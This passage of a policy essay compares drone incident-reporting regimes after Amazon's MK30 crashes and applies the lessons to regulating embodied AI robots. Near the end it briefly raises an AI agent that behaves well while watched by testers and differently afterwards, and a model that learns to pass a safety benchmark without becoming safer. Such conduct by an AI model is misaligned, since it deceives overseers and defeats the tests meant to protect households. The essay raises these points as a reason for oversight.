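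The FAA and the NTSB both announced investigations the next day, according to Shepardson's (2025) *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries but resumed them on Friday, two days after the crash. By then it had finished an internal review and said that neither the drones nor their technology was at fault. DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions* reports that Amazon introduced extra visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes.

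More inspections would shorten the time between checks, but workers put up this crane in about half an hour, so an inspection could still miss one like it. Amazon's statement is also hard to accept in full, because the MK30 carries equipment for detecting obstacles and two of the drones still flew into a large stationary obstacle in clear daylight.

The NTSB released preliminary findings the same month, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The published accounts differ slightly. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reported that the FAA's preliminary notice mentioned one drone catching fire. The NTSB described a battery fire in identical words for both drones.

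NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that copies the agency's records, lists the case as a factual report. In August 2026, ten months after the collision, the site's copy still gave no probable cause. The FAA does not appear to have changed any rule in response.

### Amazon's other crashes

The NTSB classed the Tolleson collisions as incidents, even though both drones suffered substantial damage. It had classed a less public crash, on 21 February 2025, as an accident. Amazon was testing the MK30 drone's emergency landing function at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff had placed a cart in the delivery area and an employee deliberately flew another drone above the MK30. That crash also caused substantial damage and hurt nobody.

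Paperwork probably explains why damage in a planned test on a closed range was classed as more serious than two drones falling on a working job site. Test aircraft usually fly with an experimental airworthiness certificate, whereas the Tolleson drones flew under an exemption, so substantial damage alone did not make their crash an accident.

The NTSB did not travel to Pendleton (Adam Report, *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025*, 2025), but it finished the report by May. A desk investigation can be enough when the company holds detailed flight data and cooperates, though investigators then depend heavily on what the company gives them.

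Two Amazon drones crashed during testing at Pendleton in December 2024 after their lidar mistook rain for the ground and they shut off their propellers more than 200 feet up. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports the NTSB's finding that a software update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. A whole fleet could share this fault because it was in the software. Amazon stopped deliveries in Tolleson and College Station in January 2025 and restarted them about two months later.

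In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, after dropping off a parcel, then made an emergency landing. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB declined to. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* contrasts the minor damage in Waco with the damage from the crane strike in Tolleson. An investigator with limited staff could reasonably decline such a case, but cables hang over many American yards, so regulators may learn more about everyday deliveries from the Waco incident than from a crane strike.

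Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, according to FLYING. If one in 100,000 ended like the flight in Waco, there would be 5,000 such landings a year, several times the number of accidents in all American civil aviation. The NTSB could investigate only a small sample, and the FAA would need routine reports to choose that sample well.

### What Part 108 would add

The proposed Part 108 would require companies to report much of the missing information. They would have to give the FAA the total flight hours of every drone and report unplanned landings, lost control or communication, and malfunctions that send a drone into an area where it may not fly. They would also have to report security breaches and any flight that causes more than $500 of property damage. The agency's summary gives no deadlines, and the final rule may differ.

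With flight hours, the FAA could calculate an incident rate, but that rate can mislead when companies' flights differ in length. If two companies each crash once in 10,000 deliveries, one on five-minute flights and the other on twenty-minute flights, the first crashes once in about 830 hours and the second once in about 3,300. The first looks four times as dangerous per hour, although the risk per delivery is the same. Since companies would already have to record every flight, the FAA could also ask for the number of flights without adding much work.

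The US Chamber of Commerce thinks the proposal would make companies report too much. Crenshaw (2025), in *Comments BVLOS DOT Letter*, objects that it covers unauthorised access to a loading area or to the goods on a drone, even when flight safety is unaffected. The cybersecurity clause could also cover breaches unrelated to drones. The Chamber is right about incidents such as stolen food, which would only clutter the data. But breaches of a drone company's network are worth reporting, because an intruder who reaches one drone may be able to reach the whole fleet.

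TTD's *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), a letter from a federation of 39 transport unions, asks that companies report incidents involving hazardous materials to local fire departments as well as to the FAA. The battery fire in Tolleson is a good reason to extend this to any crash that damages a large battery. Firefighters need to know within minutes what is burning, while a report to a federal database can wait a few days.

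### Europe's protected reports and Britain's published ones

Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, mechanics and certain other staff must report listed events within 72 hours, and their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the company finds a safety risk, it must send its first analysis within 30 days and normally a final one within three months. People can also report other events voluntarily. National authorities copy the reports into a shared database, the European Central Repository.

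Under the regulation, employers may not punish staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Member states must also generally not take legal action over unintended violations that they learn about only through a report, although national criminal law still applies. A remote operator who flew a drone too close to a house could therefore report it with less fear of being fired.

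These rules only partly cover small drones. If a drone needs no certificate or declaration under the EU's basic aviation law, the rules cover an event only when it kills or seriously injures somebody or involves a crewed aircraft. It is not obvious how this exception applies to every delivery drone flying under an operational authorisation. An authority can remove the doubt by requiring operators to report lost links and emergency landings as a condition of the authorisation.

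EU accident investigators can similarly decline to investigate a crash of an uncertified drone if nobody died or suffered a serious injury.

The public cannot search the European database. EASA publishes totals in its annual safety review, but many drone reports come from pilots of crewed aircraft who saw a drone nearby. The totals combine unidentified hobbyists with professional operators and do not include flight hours, so they cannot be used to calculate an incident rate for delivery companies.

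Britain kept the EU's reporting rules after leaving the Union but publishes more about individual cases. Its Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), which is independent of the Civil Aviation Authority, issues a monthly bulletin that includes drone accidents. Some accidents get a full report, but many minor ones get only a short entry. The UK Airprox Board examines near misses between aircraft, including drones, and publishes its assessments. People who do not trust their employer can report incidents confidentially to CHIRP, an independent charity that has a programme for drones.

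In the AAIB's best-known drone case, a 95 kg Alauda Airspeeder, a prototype for a racing aircraft, went out of control during a demonstration at Goodwood in southern England in July 2019. It climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace that airliners use, and fell some 40 metres from occupied houses. Although nobody was hurt, the AAIB investigated and made 15 safety recommendations, including some to the Civil Aviation Authority, which had allowed the flight.

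### China's flight data

China's 2024 drone regulations require whoever organises a flight to deal with any abnormal situation and follow the instructions of air traffic authorities. If the situation causes a flight safety problem, the organiser must report it within 24 hours of the drone landing. This deadline is much shorter than Part 107's ten days, but "flight safety problem" is vague enough that a company could decide a parachute landing in an empty park was not one.

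Drones above the smallest class must also send identification data to a national platform during flight. A regulator with this data can find possible crashes without relying entirely on the company, by looking for tracks that end mid-route, as the first Tolleson drone's did. It could then check whether the operator had filed a report. The Chinese authorities do not publish whether they do this.

Chinese authorities publish a national total of drone flight hours, which was nearly 27 million in 2024. The total covers many kinds of drone, including those that survey land or spray crops, so it cannot be used to calculate an incident rate for deliveries. China's civil aviation authority does not appear to publish a regular series of drone investigations like that of the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

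### Which system records incidents best

The table applies the six tests from the comparison of ground robots.

| System | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Exposure | Public | Effect on rules or practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Part 107 | Remote pilot | Serious injury, lost consciousness or property damage over $500 | Ten days | No | No routine case reports | FAA uses the data in writing rules |
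| US, NTSB | Operator | Death, serious injury, substantial damage to a certified drone, flyaways | Immediately | No | Yes, for cases it investigates | Recommendations; Amazon's lidar fault found |
| US, Part 108 proposal | Company | Unplanned landings, lost control, security breaches, damage over $500 | None in the FAA's summary | Flight hours per drone | Not settled | Rule not final |
| EU | Staff and company | Listed safety events, with exceptions for small drones | 72 hours for each stage | No common drone figure | Mostly totals | Authorities analyse reports for shared risks |
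| Britain | Staff and company; pilots and the public for near misses | Much the same as the EU | 72 hours for each stage | No common drone figure | Many individual cases | Recommendations after Goodwood |
| China | Whoever organises the flight | "Flight safety problem" | 24 hours after landing | Data sent during flight | National flight hours | Not public |

Britain has the strongest system, because outsiders can read about small crashes and an independent body can criticise the regulator. But it has no published measure of how much delivery drones fly. China probably has the best data for calculating an incident rate, but people under the routes cannot see the results.

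The United States could overtake both if the final Part 108 rule still requires the proposed reports and the FAA publishes them by company and drone model. The anomaly programme's protection from punishment should also cover honest reports of minor failures. Companies would then have less reason to hide lost links, and the FAA could still penalise those that failed to report them.

Faster publication would help too. The NTSB released its first findings on the Tolleson accident after about three weeks, which is quick for an accident investigation, but other drone companies flying near construction sites need the information sooner. The FAA could send every delivery operator a short alert within a day of any collision with a structure, giving the height, the type of obstacle and the time since the last inspection. The cause could be reported later.

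## What these rules suggest for embodied AI agents

A delivery robot does one job, and the office that issues its permit knows roughly where it operates. An embodied AI agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a humanoid that cooks and cleans or a street robot that runs whatever errands a shopkeeper gives it. Governments began writing rules for such machines in 2025 and 2026. They can borrow much from the rules for delivery robots, but some of those rules don't suit a machine with hands.

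### What changes with a general-purpose robot

A regulator learns much less from testing when the tasks are open-ended. Beijing lets a delivery vehicle start paid work after 240 hours of clean driving on the streets it will use. Suppose a home robot does a task every five minutes for 240 hours, or 2,880 tasks, without a dangerous failure. If it did the same task each time, its true failure rate is probably below about 0.1%. If it split the time evenly among 200 different tasks, it did each about 14 times, and its failure rate on any one of them could be as high as 19%. A robot with that failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of doing the task 14 times without failing (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). The real rate is probably lower, since a model that learns its behaviour from examples uses some of the same skills for many tasks, but testers can't be sure which skills those are.

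A software update can also make old tests out of date. Beijing requires companies to get approval before making software changes that affect a delivery vehicle's performance. Almost any change to a learned model might affect performance somewhere, so the rule would either repeatedly stop the robots or let companies decide which changes need approval.

Most of what Chicago knows about blocked pavements came from passers-by who had no stake in the robots. In a home, the only witness to a problem may be a small child or a person with dementia. The city also cannot ban robots from a kitchen as it can from a pavement.

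Finally, there may be no single operator. Starship builds and runs its own robots, but several companies usually share control of an embodied AI product. 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describe a manufacturer that designs the body, a model company, a cloud provider, an integrator that installs the system and a customer who may change its permissions. The model company may not know what the machine physically does, and the manufacturer may not be able to explain a model update, so possibly nobody understands the whole system.

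### Rules already written for embodied AI

China's first local law on embodied robots took effect in Hangzhou on 1 May 2026, according to the Hangzhou municipal government's *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026). It provides for traceable codes and a regulatory sandbox, where companies test new technology under looser rules. Hangzhou's 2025 draft defined an embodied robot broadly enough to include machines that do one complex task, so that definition could cover some delivery robots.

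The law's main purpose is to promote the industry. The draft allowed an "observation period" in which officials would prefer warnings and guidance to penalties. It required companies to report leaks of personal data to the authorities, but not injuries.

Beijing is planning for much larger numbers. Its 2026–2028 action plan, published on 11 November 2026, aims for local factories able to make 200,000 embodied robots a year. Each robot would have a code that follows it from development to recycling, and the city would build systems to verify its identity and audit its behaviour. The plan also calls for independent testing centres and research into emergency braking and electronic fences. A platform that can give each humanoid an identity opened there in June, according to the municipal government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*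 (2026).

National safety standards are at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards, including ones on humanoids' mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design. Xinhua reported that the public could comment from 3 to 9 December on the plan to write them. The ethics standard would require robots to keep reminding people that they are robots, to ask before intimate physical contact, and to have a tamper-proof code and a button that switches off emotional features. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ministry's concern about "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds", a problem that delivery rules never had to address.

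In the European Union, humanoids generally count as machinery and need the CE mark, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning need an outside assessment, according to a European Parliament summary. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that makers of self-evolving machines must log safety-related decisions and keep human intervention possible at all times. It is less clear whether a model counts as self-evolving if it learns only in the company's data centre and is sent to the robot as an update.

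A July 2026 amendment removes machinery from most of the EU's AI Act, which would have added its own duties for high-risk AI in machines (Council of the EU, 2026). Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment also postpones the act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

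Robot makers will work under the new machinery rules for about 18 months without an AI-specific duty to report incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the protection after that will depend on what the Commission writes. A companion robot that reads emotions from faces should still come under the AI Act directly from December 2027, because the machinery exception covers only the product-safety part of the high-risk rules.

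San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, was one of the first places in the United States to pass a resolution on commercial humanoids. Its supervisors approved it unanimously on 11 August 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). The resolution directs staff to draft an ordinance, so it does not itself bind companies. KQED reported that the county could become the first to require companies to pay for permits before humanoids enter the workplace.

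Ray Mueller's proposal, described in Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026), would require each robot to have an emergency kill switch and a trained person supervising it on site at all times. Models with active recalls or a pattern of catastrophic failure would not qualify. The supervision rule resembles Pennsylvania's first phase for sidewalk robots, but Mueller's proposal, as reported, has no second phase, so a company would gain nothing from a good record.

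### Staged permits and fleet caps

Staged permits should work well in workplaces and public spaces, where a city can specify and inspect the site. Shenzhen has proposed a "robot-friendly" demonstration zone, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen to open China's first 'robot-friendly' demonstration zone* (2025). A city could admit robots to such a zone for a few tasks, then allow more as they build a track record.

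Caps on the number of robots per neighbourhood make little sense for home robots. These caps keep pavements from getting crowded, but a robot in one flat does not get in the way of a robot in the next. A cap on how many home robots receive a new software version at once would be more useful.

Suppose an update contains a fault that injures someone once every 10,000 hours of use, and each robot works eight hours a day. If the company sends the update to 20,000 robots at once, it can expect 16 injuries a day until it notices the fault. If it first sends the update to 100 robots for 30 days, they work 24,000 hours, and the company can expect 2.4 injuries, with a 91% chance of at least one. It would very probably discover the fault before most customers had the update.

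A capped trial is likely to miss rare faults. If a fault injures someone once in a million hours, the trial has about a 2% chance of revealing it, and after release the full fleet would injure someone about every six days. The cap therefore has to come with reporting that continues after release. A national product regulator would have to set the cap, because no city controls what a company sends to robots elsewhere.

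### Speed, weight and falling over

A joint limit on speed and weight works for a humanoid while it is walking. A 70 kg robot moving at 5 km/h has about 68 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a person. That is well below the 200 joules that Washington State's limits imply for sidewalk robots.

But a humanoid can also fall over. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases up to 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules, nine times its walking energy. Because it can fall while standing still, a speed limit does not protect a toddler sitting beside it.

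Falling also complicates Mueller's kill switch. Cutting the power stops a delivery robot safely, but a two-legged robot that loses power while balancing may collapse on whoever pressed the button. The EU's machinery rules take a better approach to autonomous mobile machines, requiring that a supervisor be able to stop the machine or bring it to a safe position, according to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by Europe's farm machinery association. A humanoid might reach a safe position by sitting down.

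Energy is also the wrong measure for a robot's hands, because it takes very little to cut someone with a kitchen knife or tip a kettle over them. For industrial robots that work beside people, an international specification, ISO/TS 15066, already sets force and pressure limits for different parts of the human body. Those limits would suit a robot's arms, but they would not make a knife safe. The simplest rule for sharp and hot objects is to let a robot handle them only after its maker has tested that task separately, even if this annoys customers.

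### Who answers for a home robot

Suppose a home robot spills hot oil on a visitor. The manufacturer built its hand, the model company sent an update the night before, the dealer raised the arm's speed limit, and the family told the robot to hurry. The visitor cannot be expected to work out which of them was to blame.

陈 and colleagues would start by asking who controls what, including who chose the model, who set the machine's permissions, who can update or stop it remotely, and who holds the records needed to reconstruct events. These are good questions for companies to settle in their contracts with each other, but an injured person needs a simpler answer.

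The law could require the company that can remotely update and stop the robot to pay first for any harm, and let it recover the money from whoever caused the failure. That company is also best able to prevent the next injury. Shanghai's Pudong district has a similar rule for driverless cars. If two companies have this power, they should have to register one of them as responsible, and the robot's identification code could link to its name. The rule would not work if the owner installs another supplier's model, in which case responsibility should move to the owner or the new supplier.

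*AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state news magazine 瞭望, reports that Chinese lawyers and local lawmakers want national law first to establish that AI has no legal personality, then to divide responsibility among the provider, the business that deploys the system and the user. That would prevent a company from blaming the robot, but it would leave for later the harder question of how much responsibility each party bears.

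The insurance minimum should apply per robot or per injury, because Virginia's fleet-wide $100,000 would come to $5 per machine for a company with 20,000 home robots. Insurers may struggle to price such coverage at first. (Re)in Asia's *China moves to standardise clauses amid early-stage humanoid robot risks* (2026) attributes this to fast-changing technology, scarce loss history and the difficulty of allocating fault. One policy already available, 众安's *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026), covers damage to the robot itself, including from collisions and falls, but wouldn't compensate the visitor for the burn.

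### Reports from inside the home

Compulsory incident reporting with exposure data transfers to embodied AI agents better than any other delivery rule. Exposure can be measured in hours of operation, which work as well for a robot that cooks as for one that carries parcels. The hours must be broken down by software version, or the record of a safe old version will hide the dangers of a new one.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of research on attacks and defences, found few comprehensive legal or safety frameworks for humanoids and service robots. It recommends standard incident reports, certification, and guidelines for logging and analysis after incidents. The survey treats these as shared infrastructure for the whole field, which is sensible because a fault in one company's robot may come from a model that other companies also use.

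Deciding which robot failures to report is hard. Beijing aims for robots to run more than 2,000 hours between failures. If the 200,000 robots it plans to produce in one year each worked eight hours a day and just met that target, they would have 800 failures a day. Most would be stuck joints or dead batteries. A regulator could ask for monthly totals of these and a prompt report of each injury, fall onto a person, fire or loss of control. If the EU's new rules cover only serious incidents, they would miss the small ones, from which cities have learned most of what they know about delivery robots.

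Privacy is a stronger objection in the home than on the street, because the robot's cameras see bedrooms. But totals of hours and falls reveal little about a family, and the regulator doesn't need routine video. China's proposed ethics standard would require companies to delete data within set times. If the deadline is short, the recording of an injury may be gone before the injured person finds a lawyer. The standard should require the robot to keep an encrypted copy of the minutes around any reported injury, and to release it only to an investigator or the people involved.

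Some incidents will still go unreported. A company knows when its robot falls, but may not know that the robot frightened somebody or shut a door on a hand. Hospitals could help by recording whether a robot was involved in an injury, since they see patients who never contact the manufacturer.

### Investigating a learned model

Independent investigation would be at least as useful for general-purpose robots as for drones, but it would require more evidence. After the Amazon crane crash, investigators could compare flight times and heights with the time workers raised the crane. Because a learned model has no written rule for an investigator to read, the best way to examine its decision may be to replay the recorded sensor data through the same version of the model, many times if it behaves partly at random. If it makes the dangerous choice in 3 of 1,000 replays, a single replay would almost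 certainly look normal.

The replay is possible only if someone has kept that version. 陈 and colleagues warn that if the records of versions, permissions and actions don't match, contracts alone will not be enough to establish what happened. Companies should therefore have to keep every released version for some years, along with the robot's settings at the time. The EU's logging requirement covers part of this, and Beijing's plan includes research into tracing and auditing decisions.

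An agency could not investigate 800 failures a day, but it could examine deaths, serious injuries and any fault that appears in many robots at once, and sample the rest. It should also be separate from the office that promotes the industry. Hangzhou's draft required the same city departments to support robot companies and supervise them, which would put officials in an awkward position after a bad accident.

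### Whether delivery robots are any guide

A sceptic could say that slow machines with one job are a poor guide to capable ones with many. Cities could let companies learn on the streets because a 35 kg box at walking pace cannot do much damage, whatever goes wrong in its software. A robot with hands can turn on the gas or unlock the front door, so its weight is little indication of the harm it can do.

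Learning from small incidents also works only when large ones have the same causes. A thousand reports of spilled drinks would not help anyone predict that an intruder was about to take control of 20,000 home robots, or detect a capable agent that behaves well while testers are watching and differently afterwards.

The sceptic is right about those cases, and they need checks before release. Governments could require security testing and a stop control that works independently of the robot's model. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) proposes a benchmark for part of this, which would test whether a robot stays within its permitted behaviour, recovers from disturbances, keeps auditable records and lets a human override it, including after an upgrade. Any such benchmark covers only the disturbances its designers thought of, and a model may learn to pass the test without becoming safer at home.

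But the delivery rules would still help in the worst case, where an intruder takes over a fleet. The government would immediately need to know how many robots ran the affected software, where they were and which company could stop them, and a register and a responsible operator provide that. Delivery machines have also had the kind of failure that matters most for learned models, in which one fault affects many machines, as with Amazon's lidar software and Coco's bunched robots in Chicago. The offices and records in delivery law are worth copying, but it would be unwise to copy its numbers, such as 240 hours or $100,000.

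When to regulate is a separate dispute. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) takes one side in its title. Zhong Weiping took the other side on delivery vans, arguing that real use must come before standards. That argument is a good reason to delay detailed technical limits, but not registration and reporting, because without them nobody learns much from the real use.

### Local rules and the cost of a patchwork

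Companies have a better case against local rules for home robots than they had for delivery robots. A delivery company runs its own fleet, so it can program a slower speed for Coral Gables. A manufacturer that sells humanoids to households cannot build a different hand for each county, and customers will take their robots with them when they move.

European manufacturers have made a related complaint about overlapping laws. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, says that taking machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in its first year. The association lobbied for the change, so its figure is probably at the high end, but requiring companies to pay for two assessments of the same machine is hard to defend.

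Mueller's answer to the companies is that somebody has to go first. He expects the state or federal government to regulate humanoids eventually and wants San Mateo to show that permits can work. He also suggested that permit fees could pay for special firefighting equipment, which is a fair use of a local fee because county firefighters would have to respond to robot fires. But a California county's ordinances generally don't apply inside its cities, where most residents live, so the county's reach is limited.

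Local governments can reduce the patchwork of local rules themselves. Hangzhou's draft encouraged neighbouring regions to recognise one another's technical standards and test results, so a manufacturer would not have to repeat the same test in Shanghai. 瞭望 reports that Chinese experts see local AI laws as trials for a national one, but still want national law to settle liability and cross-regional problems.

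One national safety test should be valid in every city, as it is for delivery vans, and cities should decide where robots may work in public. City permits and fleet caps do little inside private homes, so households will depend on national product rules and on the manufacturer's duty to report problems.
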